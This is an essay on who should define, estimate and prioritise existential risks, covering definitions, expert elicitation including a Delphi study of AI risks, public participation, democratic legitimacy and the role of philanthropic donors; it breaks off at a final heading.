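# Who should set priorities and take part in assessing existential risk?

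## What is decided when existential risk is assessed

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. People who assess such risks identify hazards and estimate how likely and severe they are. Governments, companies and donors use these estimates when deciding what to fund, regulate or leave alone. Few people do this work, though the outcomes would affect everyone. Who should do it depends on what the work involves, and much of it isn't measurement.

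### Definitions and the people who use them

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later defined existential risks as those that threaten such life with "premature extinction" or with a drastic and lasting loss of its potential for "desirable future development".

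The revision added the words "premature" and "desirable". "Premature" excludes an extinction that physics makes unavoidable, such as one at the heat death of the universe, provided humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential. "Desirable" makes the definition depend on a view about which futures are worth having. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a shorter definition, a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Cremer and Kemp (2024) quote it in *Democratising Risk* alongside Bostrom's two and criticise it for tying the field to one group's values.

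Many writers use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of human extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes this as the more common usage and cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which referred to threats to the existence of the whole species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers the definition "the extinction of the human species" but rejects it, partly because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does.

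A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster from which humanity could recover. Writers often set the threshold at the death of a tenth or more of humanity. The category corresponds roughly to what Bostrom in 2002 called global endurable risks. One of his examples is a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Humanity could eventually recover from it, though he adds that it could be terminal for persecuted groups. The line between endurable and existential risks depends on what happens to the species as a whole, and a people facing destruction under such an empire might draw it differently.

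Three overlapping communities do most of the work on existential risk. Existential risk studies is the academic field concerned with human extinction and global catastrophe. Its members look for hazards, trace their causes, debate the ethics and propose remedies. Most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Cremer and Kemp, and private donors have given the field hundreds of millions of dollars. Effective altruism is a movement and network of donors and organisations that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and some of its members give existential risk very high priority. AI safety is the research community that works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Definitions of existential risk vary even within these communities. The *Existential risk* page of the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish,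 lists human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its examples of an existential outcome.

### Five decisions

Risk assessment in the strict sense is a matter of hazards, likelihoods and severity. In practice one choice comes before it and two come after, and anyone who settles priorities among existential risks has to make all five of these decisions:

1. What counts as a catastrophe?
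2. Which hazards should anyone examine?
3. How likely are they?
4. What level of risk is acceptable?
5. What should people do about it?

US regulators long worked with a coarser division. After a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, the Environmental Protection Agency separated risk assessment, the scientific part, from risk management, the political part. According to *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) by Daniel Fiorino, a senior policy adviser at the agency, the agency conceded that assumptions within the science could greatly affect the result. *Understanding Risk*, the National Academies' 1996 report to US agencies, went further and pointed to the choices that precede any analysis: how to define the problem, which harms to investigate, and which options to consider. Judgements also enter at every later step, and the National Academies warn that they can undermine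 the quality of the work.

The choice of hazards can depend heavily on one person's judgement. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. He left out supervolcanoes and loss of biodiversity because he thought them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. Listing hazards is also just one way to divide up the subject. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, an earlier version of their chapter, mention two alternatives. Liu and colleagues consider vulnerability (how people could come to harm) and exposure (why they are in harm's way) as well as hazards. Avin and colleagues start from the critical system under threat, the mechanism that would spread the damage, and the failure to prevent it. A researcher who starts from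 the food supply will probably set a different agenda from one who starts from nanotechnology.

Specialists have the strongest claim to decide how likely a disaster is, but they must rely partly on judgement, because a hazard that has never struck has no frequency to count. In 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% total existential risk this century as fairly typical among those who had examined the question, and said that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. The probability here is the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the current evidence. When the estimate is tiny, the chance that the analysis is wrong may exceed the estimate itself. Suppose a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and the disaster has a probability of one in a thousand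 if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from a judgement about how often experts make mistakes.

An acceptable risk is one that someone with the authority to decide is willing to let people bear, and an estimate of likelihood provides neither the authority nor the willingness. Bostrom's rule of thumb for deciding what to do, which he calls maxipok, is to choose whatever gives the best chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Anyone who applies it must already have decided what counts as a catastrophe.

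### Two hazards

Suppose all the experts agree that hazard A has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that hazard B has a 5% chance of ending technological progress for good without killing anyone.

Under a definition limited to extinction, only A is assessed, and B is left out without anyone having judged it unimportant. Bostrom's definition includes both. One of his four classes of existential risk is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible. If progress stops far below that level, he considers the loss of "comparable seriousness" to extinction. Under Ord's formula, whether B counts is unclear until someone specifies whether humanity's potential depends on further technology.

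Let V be the value of the future if neither hazard strikes, and let f be the fraction of V that remains if technological progress stops. If extinction would destroy all of V, the expected loss is 0.01 × V from A and 0.05 × (1 − f) × V from B. B is the worse hazard whenever f is below 0.8, so the ranking depends on whether a future without further technological progress would keep four-fifths of V.

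Physics and statistics can't determine f. Bostrom gives several estimates of how many lives of ordinary length the future could hold. The most cautious, which assumes that people stay on Earth, is 10¹⁶, while one that includes minds running on computers across the reachable universe is 10⁵². If the larger number measures what is at stake, and stagnation confines humanity to the smaller, f is practically zero and B is five times as bad as A. Someone who thinks that a long, decent life for humanity on Earth would be nearly as good as any other future will put f close to 1 and rank A as much worse than B. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive will expect about 80 million deaths from A, given a world population of eight billion, and none from B.

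Choosing technological maturity as the test for existential risk is a value judgement, even though some outcomes can then be classified on the facts alone. Bostrom says that extinction and permanent stagnation are specified by purely descriptive criteria, and that only his other two classes, in which humanity reaches maturity in a badly flawed form or ruins its prospects afterwards, require a value judgement. People with opposite values could indeed agree on whether technology has stopped below its maximum. But equality or the survival of particular peoples would have made an equally factual test, so someone had to choose among them. Bostrom grants this when he writes that what is to be regarded as risky at all "depends on an evaluation".

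The choice of definition also affects policy, because people who agree on all the evidence could still give a government opposite advice. Bostrom mentions a stable global regime that blocks technological change as one way progress might stop permanently. Suppose such a regime could remove hazard A. Under the extinction-only definition, this would eliminate a 1% risk and do no existential harm. But under Bostrom's definition the regime may itself be an existential catastrophe, an extreme case of response risk, which is the danger created by measures taken against another danger.

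### Reasons for letting others in

If assessing existential risk partly involves choosing among values, then being right about the facts does not by itself entitle anyone to make that choice. Entitlement depends on legitimacy. A decision or body is legitimate when the people it affects have reason to accept it even if they disagree. One source of legitimacy is procedure, where those affected had a fair say, or gave the decision-makers their authority and can hold them to account. The other is results, as when patients accept a surgeon's decisions because her patients tend to recover.

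A law can serve the substance of democracy while doing little for its procedures. Fiorino's example is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required agencies to write environmental impact statements and let citizens challenge them in court. In his view, agencies now had to consider interests they had ignored, but people took part mainly by suing.

Legitimacy from results is unusually hard to earn when assessing existential risk. Societies learned to manage car accidents, floods and epidemics by trial and error, as Bostrom observed in 2002, but nobody can learn about extinction that way. If an institute estimates a 1% risk of extinction this century and humanity survives, that does not prove the estimate was good, because humanity would most likely survive even if the risk were 10%. Experts can build a record on smaller and nearer questions, but results on the central question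 will not arrive in time to be useful, so legitimacy has to depend more on how the assessment is conducted.

Fiorino is also usually cited for three reasons to involve the public in decisions about risk. The normative reason is that people have a right to influence decisions that may harm them, whether or not this improves the decisions. The substantive reason is that lay people know or notice things that specialists miss. The instrumental reason is that participation helps an organisation reach its goals, for instance by averting lawsuits or making a decision easier to accept.

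Nuclear waste provides good evidence for the substantive reason. According to the National Academies, when US officials studied Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a repository site in the 1990s, their analyses covered health effects but left out possible economic effects on the region. The analyses also left out many Nevadans' complaint that a state with no nuclear power plants was to take the nation's waste. At Hanford, a weapons production site in Washington state, a broad working group asked for separate analyses depending on whether land would later be farmed. In both places outsiders improved the question. But they lived nearby, and nobody has local knowledge of human extinction. The substantive reason therefore applies less strongly to existential risk, and mostly to the decisions about what to count and what to look at.

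Bostrom touches on the normative reason only briefly. He finds it plausible that most of the world's population would favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation, meaning informed discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds. He may be right, but predicting what people would conclude is different from asking them. Agreement that existential risk deserves attention would also not settle whether to start with A or B.

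The instrumental reason for participation calls for caution, because an organisation can satisfy it without giving up any control over decisions. If the aim is acceptance, a consultation that calms people succeeds even if no one reads their replies.

### Telling genuine participation from nominal

The best-known account of that danger is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969), which defines participation as power and arranges its forms on eight rungs, from the least power to the most. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban districts.

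| Rung | Group | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials seat citizens on advisory boards to win their support |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials set out to cure citizens' attitudes |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information runs one way, from officials to citizens |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Citizens give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will heed them |
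| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Citizens advise and officials decide |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Citizens negotiate and make trade-offs with officials |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold most of the seats where decisions are made |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens run the programme |

Arnstein knew that her ladder was crude. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. Rowe and Frewer's *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* sorts the same practices by the flow of information between sponsors and participants, into communication, consultation and participation. The ladder has a more serious limit: it measures power over a plan, and a high rung doesn't guarantee that the plan is wise or that the citizens involved resemble the wider public. Looking at power alone can therefore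 miss nominal participation, meaning consultation that leaves the question, the options and the decision with those who already held them. Four questions cover what needs checking: who framed the question, who was in the room, what power did they have, and what changed?

Framing is the first of the five decisions because an organisation that has fixed the definition and the list of hazards can open everything else to the public while giving up little. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers ranked small playgrounds first among their wishes. Most of them did not know what else was possible, and she suggests the playgrounds might have ranked lower if the mothers had known that a free prepaid health insurance plan was an option. The mothers answered sincerely, but the choice of options had largely determined their answers.

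A well-attended public programme can still draw an unrepresentative group. In the 1970s North Carolina ran a programme on water pollution with seventeen methods of participation, from newsletters to goal-setting workshops. Fiorino reports that more than half of the participants represented an organised interest group, and that participants as a whole had above-average income and status.

Arnstein's ladder can be used to classify how much power people had, according to whether they could decide, bargain or only comment. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented some 300 residents with a finished funding proposal, took a show of hands on each part and called it participation in planning. Research that Fiorino reviews found that agencies often used participation in this way, for their own ends and without transferring any power.

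What changed is the hardest of the four to establish, because participants may agree with the plan they were shown, in which case nothing should change. A fair test is whether the organisers recorded their position beforehand and gave a reasoned response to the recommendations afterwards. A visible change may not be an improvement, so *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions* (Beierle, 1998) evaluates hearings, advisory committees and citizen juries by the social goals they achieve.

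A body can do well on three of these questions and fail the remaining one. Suppose a government draws a panel by lot from its whole population, asks it how to reduce hazard A, promises to carry out its decision, and does so. The right people took part, they had real power, and their decision changed the budget. But if nobody told them about hazard B, the officials who wrote the question had already made the larger choice of which hazard to address.

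## The case for expert judgement

Even people who want citizens to frame the question usually leave one of the five decisions to specialists, namely how likely a disaster is. Defenders of expert judgement would also let the people who understand a hazard choose what to study and advise on what to do. The public would take part mainly by electing the governments that receive the advice.

### Why specialists

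Specialists can sometimes use indirect evidence to estimate the risk of human extinction, which nobody can learn about by trial and error. Suppose asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year. About two centuries in three would pass without an impact, and someone who counted only the impacts in one of those centuries would underestimate the danger. An astronomer who also counts near misses can correct the estimate. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) use this example in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* to explain why near misses deserve study.

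The mechanisms behind these risks are also technical. One way to estimate the chance that influenza research starts a pandemic is to multiply the probability that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the probability that biosecurity then fails. Neither number means much to someone who doesn't know how such laboratories work. Similarly, Porter and Gibbons claim in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that nobody can properly understand the risk from AI with the wrong goals without a good grasp of computer science and decision theory.

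Spreading some true information could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom calls this risk an information hazard. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity asked two research groups that had made bird flu spread between ferrets not to publish their methods. It reversed its position the following March, after seeing revised papers. A public panel on engineered pandemics would face the same problem with its briefings. But most of the hazard lies in the methods, and experts can usually publish a probability and the general reasons for it without revealing them. If experts withhold much more than the methods, outsiders have no way to catch their mistakes.

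Finally, experts can act quickly when a decision is urgent. After the H1N1 swine flu appeared in March 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an emergency committee of 15 experts in April and declared a pandemic in June. Cairns points out in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem* that the WHO's assembly of 194 member states meets only once a year. Urgency is a good reason to let experts act during an outbreak, but it has little bearing on whether to spend the next decade's research money on asteroids or AI. A government can also decide in advance what its experts may do in an emergency.

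### The Delphi method and 272 AI experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' judgements. One form is the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation. Experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see how the others answered and why, and they may change their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group, and repetition removes disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

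Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method to compare 24 risks from AI. They went about it as follows:

1. They took the 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Six experts tried out the questionnaire while thinking aloud.
2. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Each expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy.
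3. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks on which they considered themselves knowledgeable. For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective ones.
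4. They also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven kinds of actor were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it.
5. In October and again in November they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments, along with summaries, some of them AI-written, and could revise. In all, 214 of them finished all three rounds.

The panel gave these five risks the highest severity scores:

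| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
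| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The severity scores are too close to support a ranking within this group. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, none fell below 5%. Three of the risks in the table were above 10%, as were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

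These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times higher. The top level also had no upper limit, so it covered both a very expensive wave of cyberattacks and human extinction. Two risks with the same probability in the table could therefore differ enormously as existential risks, and the ratings don't show which is worse.

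The experts' scores typically clustered around "substantial" harm, but they disagreed most about the extremes, giving very different weights to catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment (AI that acts against human goals), dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and the welfare of AI systems, where there is no past frequency to go by. The team asked all the experts for their three greatest concerns, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

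The panel agreed more readily about who was in danger. Most members considered AI users and the affected public among the most vulnerable, and thought the responsibility for acting lay with governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could settle many of the remaining disagreements about vulnerability, but that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values. The panel was not asked who should decide how much of this risk the public must bear.

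The team left AI welfare out of its main figures because the harm scale did not cover harm to AI systems. The scale did not directly cover harm to animals either. The team did not ask which countermeasures would work or what they would cost, so the results rank dangers but are little help in deciding where money would do the most good. The team also did not ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes happens. Adding up the 24 figures would not give that probability, because the risks overlap and are probably correlated.

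The panel was skewed towards North America and Europe, home to 79% of the experts whose region is known. Two people were in Africa. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more than their colleagues. Each expert rated only their own specialities, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about those. The team chose the experts for their knowledge and did not test how accurate their forecasts were. In forecasting tournaments, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Still, readers can weigh these limitations themselves, because the team published its data, its definitions and a selection of the experts' reasons.

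### How most published estimates came about

Few figures for existential risk are that well documented. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on catastrophic hazards and found that 45% relied at least partly on the opinion of the author or others, without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument. All the sources on AI fell into this group. Several writers cite an estimate from a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani, which he never published and the reviewers could not find online.

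Opinion can be respectable evidence. With a few hours' training, most people can learn to report accurately how sure they are. But Beard and colleagues found that few people who published subjective estimates mentioned such training or stated their uncertainty. Many surveys took place at conferences, where respondents could easily influence one another.

Calculation doesn't guarantee agreement either. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same simple model as Ron Fouchier to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, but the two estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. At least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. Fouchier had led one of the two groups in the bird flu affair, so he was assessing the safety of his own line of work.

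Beard and colleagues still support using expert judgement, but want it elicited in more structured ways, including the Delphi method. They also complain that researchers keep quoting weak estimates when better ones exist. One of the best improvements used in other fields is to test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. This is hard to apply to extinction because there are no such questions about it, and skill at predicting next year's AI milestones may not carry over. Specialists may understand how a disaster would happen far better than anyone else and still not have shown that they can estimate its probability.

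### Does justice require democracy?

Some philosophers defend a larger role for experts, or at least a smaller one for voters, without claiming that experts forecast well. Porter and Gibbons begin from John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, including an equal vote and equal access to public office, but Porter and Gibbons think they would have reason not to insist on it.

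Porter and Gibbons argue that people in the original position don't know which generation they belong to, so they want every earlier generation to have taken care to avoid human extinction. They do know how politics generally works. A single vote changes so little that voters have little reason to study the issues or give up comforting false beliefs, and politicians gain most from benefits that arrive before the next election. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk. Nobody knows which system would, so it would be unwise to rule out every alternative in advance. Porter and Gibbons compare the choice to betting on a series of races when the only horse you have seen has three legs in casts. The other horses may be worse, but you have no reason to bet on this one every time.

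They recommend "political experimentalism", which permits societies to try some non-democratic systems as long as these respect freedom of conscience and Rawls's other requirements. They claim only that the parties have a significant reason to drop the requirement of democracy, and they leave open whether other considerations, such as the importance of political equality for citizens' self-respect, outweigh that reason.

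An obvious objection to relying on experts is that large groups can judge well. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters meet these conditions on existential risk, and add that the right option is usually not on the ballot. They also acknowledge that existing democracies tend to outperform existing autocracies, but reply that untried systems might do better than both.

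That answer is fair, but it gives little reason to prefer experts. Porter and Gibbons list rule by the better informed as one experiment, but they also list rule by people chosen by lot, which would put ordinary citizens in charge. The experiments would also be hard to judge. Porter and Gibbons admit that nobody can directly observe which system prevents extinction, so a society would have to compare systems by whether their decisions look informed and far-sighted. The experiments also carry a risk. Porter and Gibbons count permanent worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe, and citizens who have given up the vote have one fewer way to stop an experiment that is leading to it.

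### Does legitimacy require participation?

A more modest argument leaves democracy in place and concerns only whether policy on controversial science needs anything more. Many scholars and officials hold that such a policy is legitimate only if scientists and citizens have debated it as equals in a special forum and legislators give real weight to the result. The standard example is the consensus conference, in which a lay panel questions experts for three or four days and then writes a recommendation for parliament. Some philosophers who reject this view have named it the Public Participation Paradigm. Their test case is genetically modified (GM) crops, which many Europeans distrust although the scientific literature contains no solid evidence of special danger.

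They review the leading theories of legitimacy and find that none requires such a forum. Many theorists say that a policy is legitimate if everyone affected could reasonably accept it. If this means what people would accept when fully informed and rational, objections based on factual mistakes don't count, and the forum becomes a way of educating the public, which supporters of participation wanted to avoid. Rawls would justify policies only by reasons that all reasonable citizens can share, which excludes the belief that GM crops are unnatural, however many participants hold it. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier would let citizens oppose a coercive law on private or religious grounds. But this applies to GM crops only if a law permitting them coerces the people who object, and holding a conference won't settle whether it does.

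Other theorists think legitimacy comes from a fair procedure of debate and voting. An ordinary parliament already provides one, and a small unelected panel may represent the country less well. A forum could still help correct the debate if, for example, the media had shut out one side. The philosophers reply that opponents of GM crops had ample opportunity to make their case in Europe and failed to convince everyone.

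Choices about existential risk have had less democratic oversight than choices about GM crops, which parliaments have debated and regulated. Researchers, donors and companies have made many of the choices about existential risk without a vote in any legislature. Many of the people at risk can't vote for the parliament that decides, because they live in other countries or haven't been born. The argument also supports expert judgement less than it seems to. If a consensus conference is unnecessary, it is because elected representatives have already considered the issue, and they can still overrule the scientists. Finally, the argument addresses only Fiorino's normative reason for participation, and leaves open whether outsiders would notice things that specialists miss.

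### When any one expert can act alone

Experts who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether to act, and sometimes one of them can act without the rest. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five laboratories have each discovered how to make a dangerous virus, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory independently decides whether to publish, with a 10% chance of deciding wrongly. Even if they all mean well, the most optimistic laboratory decides for all of them, because any one can publish alone. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty laboratories, it is about 88%.

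If the five laboratories vote instead and abide by the majority, at least three must be wrong before anyone publishes, and the chance of that is below 1%. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should defer to the group, for instance by talking it over or voting, even when they feel sure of their own judgement.

The curse is a strong argument against leaving such decisions to individuals, including experts, but it doesn't by itself favour a consensus of experts over a wider vote. If members of the public were each wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 of them would be wrong about 2% of the time, which is worse than the five laboratories, but a vote among 201 would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time, which is better. If each were wrong 60% of the time, adding more voters would make the majority more likely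 to be wrong.

These calculations hold only if people make their mistakes independently. Five virologists who trained together may share a false assumption, and if they are always right or wrong together, their vote is no safer than one person's opinion. Lay people who hear only from those virologists will probably pick up the same mistake. The curse is therefore a reason to include people with different training and different sources, whether or not they are experts. It is also a reason to keep the recipe away from anyone who could use it alone, because adding voters helps only if it doesn't also give more people the power to act.

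Unanimity would be the wrong rule, because any one of the five could then block a beneficial publication. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one would do so would again be 41%.

### How much evidence is enough

Even an excellent panel must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad each error would be. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a missed disaster, and p the probability that the danger is real. It is better to sound the alarm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is above F / (F + M). Someone who thinks a missed disaster is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should sound the alarm when p is above 1%, while someone who thinks it is four times as bad should wait until p is above 20%. If the experts estimate p at 10%, these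 two people will give opposite advice even if they agree on all the facts.

Experts can try to avoid the problem by reporting p and letting somebody else decide whether to raise the alarm. The Delphi panel did roughly this when it spread points over levels of harm, but someone had to define the levels. Saeri and colleagues put $100 billion in losses on the same level as a million deaths, which, if taken literally, equates one death with $100,000 in losses. They admit that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match, and any team that puts 24 risks on a single scale will have the same trouble.

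The usual reply is that only the value-laden steps need democratic control. Cairns gives the most careful version, using the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The WHO's guidelines had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". The WHO dropped that phrase in May 2009, and in June it declared a pandemic of a virus that turned out to be mild, in effect strongly recommending that countries activate their response plans. The Council of Europe accused the WHO of removing severity from its definition of a pandemic, and the WHO answered that it had changed only a description, not the definition.

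Cairns distinguishes two kinds of judgement. One is where to draw the boundary of a category, in this case whether a pandemic has to be severe. He calls the danger of drawing it badly "ontic risk". The other is whether the evidence shows that a particular virus falls inside the boundary, which is a matter of inductive risk. He proposes that democratic control of the boundary may be enough. A legislature defines a crime, and the courts then decide whether the accused committed it, without asking the public each time. Scientists could likewise do their research under a definition that the public or its representatives had approved.

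For existential risk, this would mean that the public, or a body answerable to it, decides what counts as a catastrophe, while experts estimate which hazards could cause one and how likely they are. This is a sensible division of labour, but experts would need a standard of proof as well as a definition. Courts also work under such a standard, and they don't invent a new one for each case. Somebody would have to tell the experts how much worse a missed disaster is than a false alarm, because that comparison can decide whether to act when probabilities are small and uncertain. Emergencies are also difficult, because a definition may need to change quickly. The WHO may have had good reason to act on a new virus before anyone knew how severe it was, but if only a democratic body may change the definition, the experts have to wait for that body to act or work with a definition that doesn't fit.

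### Who selects the experts

Under the WHO's rules, the director-general picks the members of the emergency committee and makes the final decision on its advice. In 2009 the committee deliberated behind closed doors, and Cairns concludes that no one can establish whose values it applied. The Delphi team was far more open, but it too had to decide who counted as an expert, and it let participants judge which risks they were competent to rate. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though the researchers report that the bank had no influence on how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

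The choice of experts can largely determine the answer, even when everyone acts in good faith. A committee that shared Fouchier's assumptions would have declared influenza research millions of times safer than one that shared Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and both committees would have had excellent credentials. Institutions sometimes choose the reviewers of their own projects, as physics laboratories have done for the safety of their colliders. Governments help choose the members of intergovernmental expert panels, which makes it easier to hold someone to account but also easier for politicians to favour experts who agree with them.

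An organiser can reduce the problem by publishing the selection criteria, asking members to declare their interests, and including known critics and people from neighbouring fields. But someone still has to choose the organiser, and in practice that has mostly been the research community and the donors who fund it.

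## The case for donors and research communities, and how they choose now

Donors paid for research on human extinction long before most governments took an interest, and they still decide much of what the field studies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Moskovitz, Tuna and the staff who advise them are unelected, but their defenders think this is acceptable and probably better than the alternatives.

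### Whose money it is

The argument over donors' rights intensified in January 2023, two months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism, and critics inside the movement were calling for reform. Some wanted members to decide collectively how to spend donors' money. *The EA community does not own its donors’ money*, a post on the movement's online forum, rejected that idea.

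The post first argues that the money belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna. They may ask members of the movement for advice, but taking advice on some questions doesn't commit them to obeying on all of them. The post also argues that the movement couldn't force them to hand over control. Its organisations could jointly refuse their grants, but tens or even hundreds of people would have to risk their livelihoods, and potential donors would notice how the movement treats its funders. The post adds that Open Philanthropy's leaders and staff choose grants much better than almost anyone else in the movement would, let alone a randomly chosen group.

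Donors have a right to spend their own money as they judge best, and they wrong nobody merely by choosing to fund work on asteroids rather than AI. But a donor who knows nothing about either has the same right, so it doesn't show that the current staff choose well. The post offers little evidence that they do, beyond their long immersion in the subject.

One reply to the post disputes the ownership claim. Many people in the movement took modestly paid jobs while others earned money to give away, and both sides understood this as a division of labour. Donors can still back out and keep their money, but workers can't get back the years they spent. The reply concludes that people who did valuable work under this arrangement own part of the funds, regardless of whose bank account holds them. It also mentions Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation in the movement that pays staff 30% less than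 they could earn in industry. Someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere therefore gets $140,000 and in effect donates $60,000 a year.

This argument is most convincing when a particular donor really made such a deal, and its author concedes that many donors don't believe they did. It would distribute control in proportion to each person's past impact, which the author expects to be very unequal, so it isn't an argument for democracy. People who have sacrificed nothing for the movement would get no say, though an existential catastrophe would affect them just as much.

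### Work that others neglect

Independent donors can pay for work that voters and governments would ignore. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that the organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT launched, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project started by students connected with Stanford to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme, now called MATS, has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 per cohort, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

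The political theorist Rob Reich defends such bets in general terms in *Just Giving* (2018). Foundations answer neither to voters nor to customers, so they can run slow and risky experiments that a government or a company would avoid. If an experiment succeeds, the government can take it over. Reich calls this the discovery argument. It applies well to existential risk, because the benefits of prevention are invisible and may arrive long after the next election.

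However, Coefficient chose its examples from its own successes, and a fair test would also count the early bets that failed. Neglected fields can also start to attract other funders. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field's money and publications, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as the UK, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. If that is right, the discovery argument now supports donors moving on to whatever remains neglected, but it gives them no reason to act as the field's permanent planners.

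Independent donors' choices also depend heavily on what a few people believe. Berger was initially sceptical that work on AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but they could fund it anyway because they didn't need everyone's consent, which is an advantage of independence. In early 2025 Coefficient's technical AI safety team concluded that better AI systems had made experimental safety research easier, and that the field's main shortages were now money and talent. The team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A parliament would have taken far longer to make that change and would have had to explain it to people who disagreed.

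### Who would vote?

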